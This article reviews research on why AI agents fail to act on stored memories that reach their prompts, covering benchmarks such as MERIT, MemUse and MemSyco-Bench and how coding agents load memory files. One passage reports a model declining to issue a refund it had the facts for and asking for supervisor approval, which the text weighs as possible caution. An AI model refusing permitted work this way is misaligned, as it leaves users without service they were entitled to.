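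Vinayaka advises testing a filter on questions like those the agent will face, and keeping everything unlabeled if that isn't possible. This seems sensible for allergies and other facts where one deletion could do serious harm, but it is less clearly right for average accuracy. Across the six error levels, always filtering scored 64.1%, never filtering scored 56.9%, and choosing by a test at each level scored 65.5%. Those averages depend on how often each error level occurs, which can't be inferred from randomly corrupted labels on template-written questions.

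### What Claude Code and Codex load

Two widely used coding agents have similar rules for what goes into every session and what doesn't.

Anthropic's Claude Code has two kinds of memory. People write CLAUDE.md files, which contain instructions such as coding standards. Claude writes auto memory, which holds preferences, corrections and facts about the project that it can't work out from the code. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of auto memory.

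The limit on auto memory applies to a file called MEMORY.md, and Claude Code doesn't automatically load anything in that file past the limit. According to *How Claude Code Memory Works*, a third-party guide, MEMORY.md is an index, and separate topic files such as "debugging.md" hold the details. In the deployment example, the index might contain the line "Deployment: keys and servers", with the change to key B in a topic file. On Thursday, the model would see the line but would still have to open the topic file. A good index line makes that likely because it shows that there is something to look up.

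OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads instruction files called AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex starts at the top folder of a project, works down to the folder in use, and joins the files in that order. Later files override earlier ones, and Codex stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB by default. The most specific instructions come last, so they take priority when they fit, but they are also the first to be left out when the files exceed the limit. Vaughan (2026), in *AGENTS.md Advanced Patterns*, cites a user's bug report that a test version of Codex cut AGENTS.md at 32 KB without a warning and ignored instructions near the end.

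Codex can also carry preferences and project conventions over from earlier sessions, but this feature is off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other project documentation, rather than relying on memories alone.

Loading a rule into the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Anthropic describes both kinds of Claude Code memory as context, not enforced configuration. A rule that must never be broken, such as a ban on publishing without approval, needs a check in ordinary software as well.

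### A profile in every prompt

*Keep It InMind* tested permanent content on the same 125 indirect requests for which search had found few of the needed facts. After each of the 47 sessions, GPT-5-mini rewrote a single text file about the user, with one fact per line. The file was limited to 200 lines and 25,000 bytes, about as much as Claude Code loads from auto memory. The whole file then went into every prompt, with no search.

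With this profile, GPT-5-mini applied the needed fact in 68.8% of tasks, compared with at most 16.0% for any search in the original experiment and 84.0% when the prompt contained the fact alone. It also answered 98.4% of the direct questions correctly, and since the profile was its only source of information about the user, the fact must have been there for nearly every task.

If the fact was in the file for 98.4% of tasks and the model applied it in 68.8%, the model used about 70% of the facts it had. It used 84% when facts were given alone, and at most about 83% when Jetriever delivered them among five exchanges. The other lines in the profile may have distracted the model, or the updater may have shortened some facts too much. The estimate is rough because a human expert found that the judge had scored 9 of 93 direct answers too generously.

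MemoryOS also puts a user profile in every prompt, but it reached only 14.4% with the larger embedding model. The profile can rarely have contained the needed fact, since that fact was somewhere in the prompt for only 7.2% of tasks.

The two systems choose those facts differently. The updater for the simple profile kept a fact only if it would change the agent's advice, or if forgetting it would upset or harm the user. MemoryOS promotes material from past conversations according to a "heat" score, which *Keep It InMind* groups with recency and frequency as substitutes for importance. If a user mentions a nut allergy once and then spends weeks discussing a kitchen renovation, a rule based on activity would probably favor the renovation.

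The selection rule may not explain the whole difference. MemoryOS used GPT-4o-mini to manage its memory, while the simple profile used the newer GPT-5-mini, and the two stored facts in different formats. The instruction to keep facts that change advice also matches what InMind tests, since every task depends on such a fact. The team calls the profile a diagnostic test, not a controlled comparison. A fairer test of the selection rule would give MemoryOS the same updater and instruction as the profile and leave the rest of MemoryOS unchanged.

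Even with a good rule, a profile has limited room: 200 lines over 47 sessions is about four lines per session. A user who mentioned one lasting fact a day would fill the file in less than seven months, after which each new fact would have to replace or merge with an old one. The updater would then have to predict which facts will matter. An allergy is clearly worth keeping, but "I just accepted an offer at Google" might look expendable until the user asks about buying a competitor's stock. The agent must again rely on search to find facts left out of the profile. Which facts to keep also depends on the agent's job, since a medical assistant and a coding agent need different ones.

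A profile also has to be kept up to date. In this test, an LLM rewrote the whole file after every session, and any rewrite could drop a line. An updater that kept each line 99% of the time at each rewrite would lose almost a third of them over 38 sessions. GPT-5-mini did much better, but no one has tested it over several years of use or with a file that is always full. The profile also takes up part of every prompt, even when the request doesn't need it.

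Permanent profiles also raise a privacy concern. Some InMind tasks involve facts such as domestic violence, immigration status or a medical condition. When the agent searches its memory, such a fact enters the prompt only if a request seems to call for it. A permanent profile includes the fact even when the user asks for a corn recipe, and the agent might mention it while someone else is reading the screen. *Keep It InMind* warns that its results are not a recommendation to use permanent profiles in real products.

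### Letting the agent choose what to read

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that pasting records into the prompt gives the agent no control over which records it receives or when. An agent with a search command has that control, but a record then reaches the prompt only if the agent chooses to read it.

In an experiment from *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent takes over a business with falling results and receives six one-line memories, each linked to the record it came from. The agent can read two of these records before deciding what to do. One memory is a warning not to repeat a targeted discount that lost the company customers. A competitor then cuts its prices again, which makes a discount tempting.

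In the main version of the test, a newer record has withdrawn the ban. The memory hasn't changed, but if the agent asks for the memory's source, it receives both the original record and the withdrawal. The search can't fail, so the agent misses the withdrawal only if it uses both reads on something else.

Six models from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, including Claude Opus 5, followed the outdated ban in 116 of 150 runs. In 118 runs, they did not read the critical record. In the other 32, they chose to read it and always made the decision that the current record supported. As in the canceled hike example, the models acted on an outdated memory because the correction was not in their prompts.

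Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the critical record. The number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across ten more models, it rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. When the ban was still valid, forcing the agent to read the record hardly changed its decisions, so the improvement came from what the record contained.

The wording of the memory seems to have discouraged checking. Across all the runs in the first experiment, agents chose the record in 20.1% of cases when the memory stated the ban and in 66.9% when Nakayashiki had removed the ban from it. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a plausible reason is that agents see less need to check a memory with a clear result and a clear rule than a vague one.

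Letting agents read more records helped a great deal. In a follow-up experiment, agents that could read one, two, three or four of the six records chose the critical one, the ban, 5.3%, 17.0%, 41.7% and 88.7% of the time. Choosing at random would give 16.7%, 33.3%, 50.0% and 66.7%, so agents chose the ban less often than chance with one to three reads and more often with four. However, few real stores are small enough for an agent to read two-thirds of the records.

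Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory made no clear difference. With two reads, a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on an action the agent is considering raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. The test suited this instruction because the outdated memory limited the action the agent was inclined to take, and only three of the six memories stated any limit. In a store with hundreds of rules, the agent might use its reads to confirm rules that are still valid.

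One researcher ran all the versions, using invented business situations and a store of six memories. The results show that current models can make this mistake very often under these conditions, but not how often real agents face such conditions. Forcing the critical record into the prompt isn't a usable remedy, because someone would have to know in advance which record is critical.

In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent decides when to remind the task agent of stored information. It manages the memory, checks the task agent's progress at fixed intervals, and each time either adds a reminder to the prompt or adds nothing. This avoids both a permanent profile and the need for the task agent to know that it should search, but the memory agent must still judge what is relevant.

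No published study appears to measure how often an agent with a memory-search command fails to use it when a task requires a search. Nakayashiki's rate of 118 missed records in 150 runs is the closest figure, but those agents always used both their reads and chose the wrong records.

*Lost in the Request* (2026) offers less direct evidence, since it tested how the wording of a request affects an agent's use of tools, not memory stores. On WorkBench, a set of workplace tasks, rewriting requests in a formal style raised the share of tasks with no tool calls from 0.4% to 12.2%. On ToolTalk, another benchmark, indirect wording reduced the share of required tool calls that agents made by 11.3 percentage points, with no clear increase in incorrect actions. If memory searches respond in the same way, an indirect request would match the stored fact poorly and also make the agent less likely to search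 for it.

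## Facts in the prompt that the agent does not act on

The agent may still try to publish with key A even when Thursday's prompt contains "The deployment key changed to B." The prompt might also contain an older note that gives key A. The release might need both a key and a server name, and the agent might get only one right. It might read the record at the start of a long job and run the publishing command thirty steps later, or it might have settled on a plan before the record arrived. An agent can also misread the conditions under which a memory applies, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out.

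Researchers have tested only some of these causes by experiment. There is good evidence for outdated values and for distracting text that closely resembles the text the model needs. The evidence for delays and existing plans comes mostly from logs, which can show that an agent left a fact unused but not why.

### How MERIT measures use

MERIT, the benchmark by Mishra and Mishra, measures how often an agent acts on a fact it has received. Its tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, and the agent has tools that issue refunds, change settings or create calendar events. Each group of four to six sessions involves the same customers or systems. When first stating a fact, the user tells the agent not to act on it yet, so only a later session tests whether the agent uses it. Easy tasks need one fact and medium tasks need several. In hard tasks, the user revises a fact's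 value before the agent has to use it, and only the latest value is correct.

Besides running the leak check described earlier, MERIT keeps each value unique within its group of sessions, so a match in the agent's actions can't come from a different fact.

MERIT uses a simple text search to look for the needed values, such as a refund amount of 42.50, first in the memory text and then in the agent's tool calls. It counts an episode as ignored if the memory text contained every needed value but the tool calls were missing at least one.

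The Ignore Rate of 0.45 given earlier comes from the hard tasks with embedding search, where GPT-4.1-mini acted on the latest value in 30 of 55 episodes. With a simpler keyword search, the Ignore Rate was 0.53.

The true rate is probably lower, because the text search misses values that the agent has reformatted. If it missed uses in 7% of these 55 episodes, as it did in the human review, the corrected rate would be about 0.38. With only 55 episodes, the margin of error is about 13 points in either direction, and probably more, because some episodes belong to the same group of sessions.

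### Old values beside new ones

In the logs, when search returned both an old value and the new one, undated, agents averaged the two, asked the user, or chose the old one. So part of the 0.45 comes from choosing wrongly between two memories rather than failing to use memory. Mishra and Mishra don't report how many of the 25 episodes were of each kind.

Their comparison of memory designs supports this explanation. One design has an LLM rewrite a summary after every session, and another keeps a store of facts and replaces each old value with the new one. Both have usually discarded the old value before the task begins. The table gives the percentage of hard tasks completed in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order. GPT-4.1-mini managed the memory in every case, so only the agent's own model differs between columns.

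| Memory design | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 90 / 95 / 30 | 70 / 45 / 60 | 70 / 38 / 37 |
| Rewritten summary | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 100 | 98 / 80 / 100 |
| Fact store that overwrites | 100 / 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 93 / 90 / 90 |
| Full transcripts | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

With embedding search, every model scored 60% or less in at least one domain, though not always the same one. Results also varied between runs with different random seeds, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% in three customer support runs. The Ignore Rate of 0.45 comes from a single run, so another run could easily have given a different figure.

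With the full transcripts, every agent completed every task, even though the transcripts also contain the old value. This is presumably because a transcript shows which value came later. An old value seems to cause failures mainly when the agent can't tell that it is old.

Some of the 25 episodes are closer to delivery failures than to use failures. If the task depends on which of two refund amounts is current, a search that returns both without dates hasn't delivered the detail the agent needs.

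GPT-4.1-mini also did worse when search results put old values back in the prompt. It completed 50–80% of the hard tasks, compared with 75–100% with the fact store alone. Vinayaka found that deleting outdated facts improved results. This is clearer evidence that old values do harm, because the current fact was in the prompt with or without the filter.

A competing value can also come from the model's training. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model was asked which sport is associated with "goaltender". It answered "ice hockey", but the expected answer was pesäpallo, a Finnish ball game. Over 100 questions, the model answered 19% correctly with no history, 37% with a history of about 6,000 tokens, and 97% when given only the right evidence. The increase from 37% to 97% overstates the effect of removing distractions, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the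 evidence and also changed the prompt.

*MemSyco-Bench* describes answers in which the agent acknowledges the newer memory but still tailors part of its response to the old one.

Mishra and Mishra also ran the customer-support part of the hard tasks on Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model. It completed all the tasks with transcripts, summaries or the overwriting fact store, but only 75% with embedding search. This result covers only one domain and one model, but it suggests that newer models still have the problem.

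### An agent that doubts its memory

Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the same customer-support tasks even with full transcripts. In the failed cases, it quoted the right refund amount but declined to issue the refund. It wrote that the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages" and asked for a supervisor's approval.

A user who renegotiates a refund over several sessions resembles someone attempting fraud, so declining to act on the fact may be good behavior in a real support agent. If the agent needed approval, the fact wasn't yet valid for the task, and declining to act on it wasn't an availability failure. The text search can't detect this and would count the episode as ignored.

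Mishra and Mishra recommend comparing each model's results with its own score on full transcripts. If a model scores 75% with full transcripts and also 75% with search, the search score probably reflects its caution more than its memory. They base this on 50 episodes per memory design in one domain, so it isn't clear how common such caution is.

### Tasks that need several facts

The evidence that agents struggle to combine facts is weaker. With full transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini completed only 60% of MERIT's medium tasks in customer support, but 100% in IT operations and 95% in personal assistance, so the number of facts can't fully explain the customer support result.

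Mishra and Mishra suggest, based on the logs, that agents act on the facts closest to the wording of the task and not on the rest. In the deployment example, an agent asked to "push the release to the backup server" would be more likely to act on the record about the server than the one about the key. This explanation is plausible but untested. A test would have to change only the wording of the request and keep the facts and the correct actions the same.

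The tracing method is also less reliable on these tasks. With full transcripts, the Ignore Rate reached 0.50, although the agent completed at least 60% of the tasks in every domain. If the transcripts contained all the needed values, then for at least 10% of the tasks in some domain, the text search must have counted the agent as ignoring a value even though the agent completed the task. When a task needs several values, reformatting just one of them is enough to cause this.

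### Position and distracting text

Moving the relevant document to the middle of a long prompt could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 points. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models still have this weakness. Each model received 20 documents per question, only one of which contained the answer, and answered the same 500 questions per language with that document in five different positions.

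In English, the gap between the best and worst document positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Chance could account for some of a 2-point gap. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Most models still did slightly better when the document came at the beginning or end. Training on long texts may explain part of the improvement since GPT-3.5. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that such training reduced the weakness in the middle for one model, Hunyuan-A13B.

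In their study of position, Li and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models with and without extended reasoning, and both gave more uniform results with it. For one of the models, they examined 65 questions on which reasoning had helped. The most common cause of failure they could identify was conflicting text. In 38% of these cases, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had missed the most relevant document. The other cases had no clear explanation.

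The other 19 documents in this test were random, so a capable model can easily ignore them. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used text that is much harder to ignore. They placed a school-level math problem in the middle or at the end of a prompt and surrounded it with other math problems with solutions, other math problems without solutions, or ordinary prose.

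The table gives results for the four newest models. The first three columns show accuracy in 8,000-token prompts filled with unanswered problems. The last column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from end to middle in 64,000-token prompts filled with worked solutions.

| Model | Problem at the end (%) | In the middle (%) | In both places (%) | Change with worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
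| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 100 | −32 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 96 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 96 | −4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 98 | +2 |

Three of the four models performed steadily when the surrounding problems had solutions, even in a prompt eight times as long. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, all four did much worse on a problem in the middle of the prompt, which suggests that the kind of text matters more than its length. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so small differences mean little.

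In an analysis of five older models, wrong answers often came from solving the wrong problem. When the problem the models were asked to solve was in the middle, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

This is only indirect evidence about memory, because Zhang and colleagues moved the task, not a fact needed for it. In most agents the user's latest request comes near the end of the prompt, where these models did well. The experiment did not test the closest parallel in memory, in which the record of one server's key is surrounded by records of other servers' keys and the agent might pick the wrong one.

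Unrelated text seems to do much less harm. In *What Should an Agent Remember?*, adding nine irrelevant facts to the required one lowered the accuracy of FLAN-T5-large, a small, old model, by only 1 point. Likewise, in the earlier comparison with *Keep It InMind*'s control, Jetriever's four extra exchanges did little harm.

### Unused memories in 8,000 coding runs

MERIT's method requires knowing in advance which value each task needs. MemUse, by Xu, Li and Xu, instead examines whatever memories an agent receives during ordinary work. They applied it to the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from 12 Python projects. An agent based on GPT-6 Luna worked through all 500 tasks four times with each of four memory setups, for 8,000 episodes, and another four times without memory.

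MemGovern lets the agent search a fixed library of cards about past bugs and fixes. Mem0 adds search results to the prompt at the start of each task. The researchers ran it with and without a memory area shared between projects, but the agent never used that area, so the two setups were the same in practice. TencentDB Agent Memory adds general working principles and lists of available documents and skills to every model call.

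MemUse's LLM judge assesses each memory at the step where the agent receives it, and credits the memory only with actions that the rest of the prompt and the agent's earlier plans don't explain. Suppose a memory says that a function called fetch() should wait between retries, and the agent adds a delay in the next step. If the agent had already planned to add a delay before receiving the memory, the memory gets no credit. If the agent had only wondered whether to add one, the memory's influence is undetermined. If the agent had only displayed the code, the judge counts the memory as acted on. The judge doesn't count an identical copy of a memory again while an earlier copy is still in the prompt.

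In the table, an "unused" entry is a relevant one that the agent did not act on, mention, or use to open a fuller version. The acted-on entries include a few that the judge considered irrelevant.

| Memory setup | Relevant entries | Unused (%) | Unused entries with new information (%) | Entries acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 1,247 | 51 | 59 | 112 |
| Mem0, with shared area | 571 | 80 | 49 | 121 |
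| Mem0, without shared area | 571 | 77 | 48 | 160 |
| TencentDB | 4,118 | 75 | 90 | 321 |

The agents solved 72.7–73.4% of tasks with memory and 73.0% without it. The four runs without memory differed from one another by more than this, ranging from 71.8% to 75.0%.

### Why agents may be right to ignore a relevant entry

A MemUse entry is relevant if it applies to the task or to what the agent is currently trying to do, which is a much weaker condition than being critical. For example, an incorrect diagnosis of the current bug is relevant, but an agent is right to ignore it. In every setup, the judge found evidence confirming only a minority of the relevant entries, though most of the others were unverified rather than wrong.

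An agent can also safely ignore entries that repeat information it already has. If the bug report names the faulty file, the agent doesn't need a memory that names the same file. MemUse's rules would rarely credit such an entry with the agent's action, because the bug report explains the action equally well. In MemGovern and Mem0, 41–52% of the unused relevant entries repeated information the agent already had or confirmed something it suspected.

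The high figure for TencentDB has a different explanation. Its block of general working principles was always relevant and appeared in 1,996 of the deliveries that the judge assessed, so it probably accounts for almost half of the setup's 4,118 relevant entries. If such a block recommends running tests and the agent runs them, MemUse doesn't count this as use, because agents run tests anyway. The entry can therefore be counted as unused even when the agent follows all of its advice.

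Entries that were relevant and new to the agent but went unused are the most likely failures to use memory. They made up about 30% of relevant entries for MemGovern, 37–39% for Mem0 and 67% for TencentDB. Even these percentages are a poor measure of how often agents ignore critical facts, because an agent may not need a hint that is new and relevant.

The nearly equal success rates with and without memory also don't show whether agents ignored facts they needed, since an agent that ignored such a fact would fail in both cases. The 73% of tasks that agents solved without memory are more informative, because no stored fact was critical in those runs. For the other 27%, MemUse can't show how many failures agents would have avoided by using a stored fact.

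At least one failed task looks like a case of ignored advice. A MemGovern card recommended repairing both a subset check and an equality check. The agent used the card to repair the subset check, saw that the equality error remained, and decided to leave it. MemUse counts the card as used and beneficial, so the 51–80% excludes this failure. Counting whole entries can therefore miss use failures as well as overstate them.

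It is also uncertain how reliable the judge is. Xu, Li and Xu checked that it had read the evidence it cited, but they didn't compare its judgments with human ones. The judge also received the correct solution to each task, which may have made relevant entries easier for it to recognize than for the agent.

### Delay between reading and acting

Agents often don't use a memory as soon as they receive it. In the coding runs, agents acted on 714 entries. They first acted on 52% of these at a later step than the one in which the entry arrived, and on 11% at least five steps later. For Mem0, whose search results stay in the prompt throughout the task, 67–74% were first used at a later step. A test that checked only the agent's next action would have missed about half of all uses.

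These figures don't show that delay causes agents to ignore facts. Delay can be measured only for memories that agents eventually used, and the others might have gone unused regardless of the delay. Testing the effect would require giving the agent the same fact either two or twenty steps before it is needed, with everything else unchanged.

A long task also fills the prompt with the agent's own earlier actions, which can distract it. *TIDE* (2026) compared agents that could see all their earlier steps with agents that saw only the task and the latest observation. In FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation game, several models did worse with the full history. This history covered only one task, so the result may not apply to long-term memories from earlier sessions.

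The same experiments measured how often agents repeated a sequence of actions that had just returned them to where they started. The agent's prompt already contained evidence that the sequence achieved nothing. In FrozenLake, these loops made up 63% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's actions and 32% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's. For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, they made up no more than 0.2% in any of five environments. This simple form of use failure seems to have almost disappeared in larger models.

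### Plans already formed

Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, describes an agent that failed to use facts in its prompt. Since January 2026, one developer has worked with Claude Code on a research program that now has 633,000 lines of code. Early in the project, Claude Code proposed building a subsystem in three sessions in a row, although the subsystem already existed but wasn't in use, and its design documents were in the prompt each time.

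Helwig then added a rule requiring the agent to consult an inventory before it proposes new infrastructure, and a program that adds a warning when a request seems to involve building a subsystem that already exists. The warning names the existing subsystem. The repeated proposals stopped, but both changes took effect together while the rest of the project was also changing, so either one could have been the cause.

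This is a single project, reported by the person who built its memory tools, with no comparison period. The incident happened months before automatic logging of the memory system began in July. The report is still useful evidence that the failure can occur in real work, over several sessions, and without an outdated value to explain it.

The cause is unknown. Helwig suspects that agents, like people, skim text that is often irrelevant. Another possible cause is that design documents look much the same whether or not anyone has built the system they describe. The agent may also have decided how to solve the problem before it considered what already existed.

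*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) offers some evidence about that last explanation. The researchers planted complete solutions where agents would find them, for example as a file called solution.sh in the working folder. An LLM judge then classified the attempts in which an agent found the solution but did not use it.

Across two models and three benchmarks, the agent did not acknowledge the solution in 50.0% to 99.6% of these attempts. It stated a preference for its own approach in only 0.2% to 4.9%, and it never suspected a trap. So agents rarely weighed the solution against their own plan and rejected it. But an agent already following a plan might also pass over the file without comment, and the judge could not detect that. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show agents the same solution before and after they had chosen a plan.

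## How often it happens, and at which stage

Published rates of failure to use a fact that has reached the prompt range from 4% to 80%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the denominator, and one agent could get very different rates under the four described here. Yuan and colleagues divide use failures by all questions, and *MemSyco-Bench* divides them by wrong answers. Mishra and Mishra divide by only the episodes in which the needed values reached the prompt. Xu, Li and Xu divide by the number of relevant memories, whether or not the task needed them.

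Researchers also define the stages differently. In one test case from Garg and colleagues, a woman named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store contains that condition, but the search returns a vaguer record, that she writes "only during certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model answers "Maybe". Garg and colleagues call this a retrieval failure, because the condition never reached the prompt. Yuan and colleagues would probably call it a utilization failure, because they count retrieval as successful if the search results include at least one relevant record.

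Some low scores have causes other than memory. *MemAudit* (2026) first checks whether a task could have brought up the fact, and then whether the user ever disclosed it. It attributes a failure to the memory system only if the conversation contained enough evidence. A study without these checks will count some facts the agent never had as lost.

### An invented example with 1,000 tasks

In an invented example, an agent faces 1,000 tasks that each need one fact. It has stored the fact for 900 of them, retrieves it for 600, and applies it in 480. A better retriever then delivers 840 of the 900 stored facts, but the model is unchanged and still applies 80% of the facts it receives.

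| | Old retriever | Better retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Fact is in the store | 900 | 900 |
| Fact reaches the prompt | 600 | 840 |
| Agent applies the fact | 480 | 672 |
| Delivery failures | 300 | 60 |
| Use failures | 120 | 168 |
| Use failures as a share of both | 29% | 74% |

The agent is much better after the change, since availability failures fall from 420 to 228. But the share of failures that happen after delivery rises from 29% to 74%, and a reader who saw only that share might conclude that the model had become worse at using its memory. A share of errors is therefore a poor measure of how well a model uses what it receives. The 80% does measure this, and it stayed the same.

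The results also depend on how losses are measured. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) locates losses by repeating a test with perfect components. The agent first runs normally, then with a perfect search of its own store, and then with the needed evidence placed directly in the prompt. If the invented agent used the old retriever and still applied 80% of whatever it received, it would score 48%, 72% and 80% in these three runs. By this method, search accounts for 24 points of the loss, writing for 8 and use for 20.

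Sorting the same agent's 520 failed tasks by the first step that went wrong attributes 30 points to search, 10 to writing and 12 to use. These figures differ from those of the repeated runs because a perfect search would deliver 300 more facts, of which the model would fail to apply 60. Those 60 count as search failures in the sorting but as use failures in the repeated runs. Sorting helps a developer see what happened in a particular task, while the repeated runs are better for estimating how much an improvement would gain.

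### Direct questions about past conversations

Yuan and colleagues give the most complete breakdown of failures on ordinary questions. They had an LLM judge sort GPT-5-mini's wrong answers by cause for each of the nine combinations of writing and searching described earlier. Retrieval failures affected 11.4–46.3% of all questions, and use failures affected 3.9–8.1%. In another 0.4–1.4%, the answer contradicted the retrieved memories.

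The table shows the weakest and strongest of the three search methods. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions. The last column is the number of use failures divided by the number of questions with no retrieval failure, which gives a rough estimate of how often the model fails when the search succeeds.

| Store and search | Retrieval failures (%) | Use failures (%) | Use share of both (%) | Use failures when search succeeded (%) |
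|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks, BM25 | 35.3 | 5.1 | 13 | 7.9 |
| Raw chunks, hybrid | 11.4 | 6.2 | 35 | 7.0 |
| Extracted facts, BM25 | 46.3 | 3.9 | 8 | 7.3 |
| Extracted facts, hybrid | 15.1 | 6.9 | 31 | 8.1 |
| Session summaries, BM25 | 29.8 | 6.4 | 18 | 9.1 |
| Session summaries, hybrid | 18.2 | 7.1 | 28 | 8.7 |

The real data show the same pattern as the invented example. With extracted facts, better search raised the use share from 8% to 31%, while the model's failure rate on questions where the search succeeded barely changed. That rate stays between 6% and 10% across all nine combinations.

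For questions like these, GPT-5-mini uses most of what it receives, and Yuan and colleagues are right that improving search would help more than improving the reader. The estimate slightly overstates how well the model uses search results, because some correct answers may not have needed them. It also slightly understates this, because a question that needs two facts counts as a use failure when search returns only one.

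The retrieval failures include cases where the system never stored the detail. Raw chunks keep every detail, so comparing other formats with them roughly separates these cases from search misses. With hybrid search, the retrieval failure rate was 3.7 points higher for extracted facts than for raw chunks, and 6.8 points higher for summaries. Lost details probably explain much of that difference, although a record's form also affects how easily a search finds it.

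Losses at the writing step can be far larger. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) compared the claims in an agent's source material with what its memory system had captured. The system missed 58% of the claims at the easiest difficulty level and 88% at the hardest. Its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 50% throughout, so that score did not reflect the increase in missed claims.

### Updated preferences and conflicting evidence

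*MemSyco-Bench* reaches the opposite conclusion from Yuan and colleagues. For three memory systems, Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, it reports that 61–62% of all errors occurred after the search had found the relevant memory. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. *MemSyco-Bench* has five kinds of task, and in three of them the correct answer requires the agent to set a memory aside or limit its influence. For example, a user's fondness for Sydney has no bearing on which city is Australia's capital. An agent that answers "Sydney" has relied too much on a retrieved memory, which is the opposite of failing to use it, so the 61–62% can't serve as a rate of use failure.

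The figure is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark's other results for A-Mem. On three of the five tasks, A-Mem found the relevant memory but the model still answered wrongly in 64%, 74% and 75% of all cases. Given A-Mem's accuracy on the other two tasks, these failures alone make up about 70% of its errors across all five. It seems safest to read the published figure as "most errors".

One of the five tasks closely fits the definition of an availability failure. In it, a user states a preference and later changes it, and the agent has to follow the new one. *MemSyco-Bench* reports how often each system retrieved the old version, the new version or both, and how often the model answered correctly in each case. The table below combines those figures. The last column covers cases where the search returned at least one version.

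| Memory system | New preference reached the prompt (%) | Correct when it did (%) | Errors made with the new preference in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9 | 24 | 99 |
| Mem0 | 95.1 | 34 | 94 |
| LightMem | 25.4 | 34 | 21 |

When the memory system returned the new preference, Qwen3-8B applied it equally often with Mem0 and LightMem. Yet use failures made up 94% of the errors with Mem0 and only 21% with LightMem. LightMem's share was lower because its search was worse. It usually returned only the old preference, so most of its errors were delivery failures.

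Retrieving old versions of a preference also lowered accuracy. The model was right 53% of the time when Mem0 returned only the new preference, but 26% of the time when it returned both the old and the new. This agrees with the results from MERIT.

The same team sorted errors on four older benchmarks, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval. In 47.4–66.1% of all cases, the answer was wrong and the search results lacked the needed evidence. In only 5.8–13.7%, the answer was wrong even though the search results contained the evidence. These use failures therefore made up at most about 22% of the two kinds of error combined. The same researchers did both analyses, so the difference in results is more likely due to the choice of tasks than to the sorting method.

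### Filling in tool calls

Agents also need stored facts to fill in commands, as in the deployment example. In *Mem2ActBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models and seven memory systems on 400 such tasks. A typical request, such as "book that flight", leaves out details that the agent must fill in from earlier sessions. To check that each task needed memory, they gave another LLM only the request and the tool's documentation, and kept the task only if that LLM failed.

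They sorted wrong tool calls into five classes:

- The search missed the needed fact.
- The search found the fact and the agent didn't use it.
- The agent invented a value where it should have kept the tool's default.
- The agent corrupted a long value, such as a web address.
- The agent chose the wrong tool.

Search misses were the largest class of failure even for the strongest memory systems. As systems improved, the second class, facts that were retrieved but not used, grew substantially. Shen and colleagues conclude from this that retrieval alone isn't enough. That may be true, but the growth is weak evidence for it. As the invented example shows, a better search would raise the share of unused facts even if the model used retrieved facts as well as before.

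A second experiment, by Shen and colleagues, gives firmer evidence. They compared no search, several ordinary searches and a perfect search that returned exactly the right memories. They scored the values in the agent's tool calls by F1, which combines the share of supplied values that are correct with the share of required values that the agent supplied. F1 was 10.0 with no search, 30.7 with the best ordinary search and 53.8 with the perfect one.

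Even with a perfect search, 46 points were still missing, twice the 23-point gap from which Shen and colleagues conclude that search quality is the main bottleneck. Some of those 46 points aren't failures to use a stored fact, because the largest source of wrong values was fields the user had never mentioned. Some reference answers may also be wrong, since human reviewers accepted only 86.7% of the sampled cases in which the system had resolved conflicting facts. Even so, it's clear that these models often fill in a tool call badly after a successful search, so the results support improving both stages.

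### Coding tasks

*VibeMemBench* (2026) breaks down coding agents' failures by stage. It has 111 tasks from 90 software projects, and automated tests check whether the agent succeeded. For every task, an earlier piece of work on the same project contains a useful lesson. To confirm this, the researchers kept only tasks on which a short note about the earlier work raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate.

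Four memory systems then built their own records from each project's history. Before each task, the system selected one record and the program put it in the agent's prompt. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system, agents did no better with memory than without it, though most of the differences were small enough to be chance.

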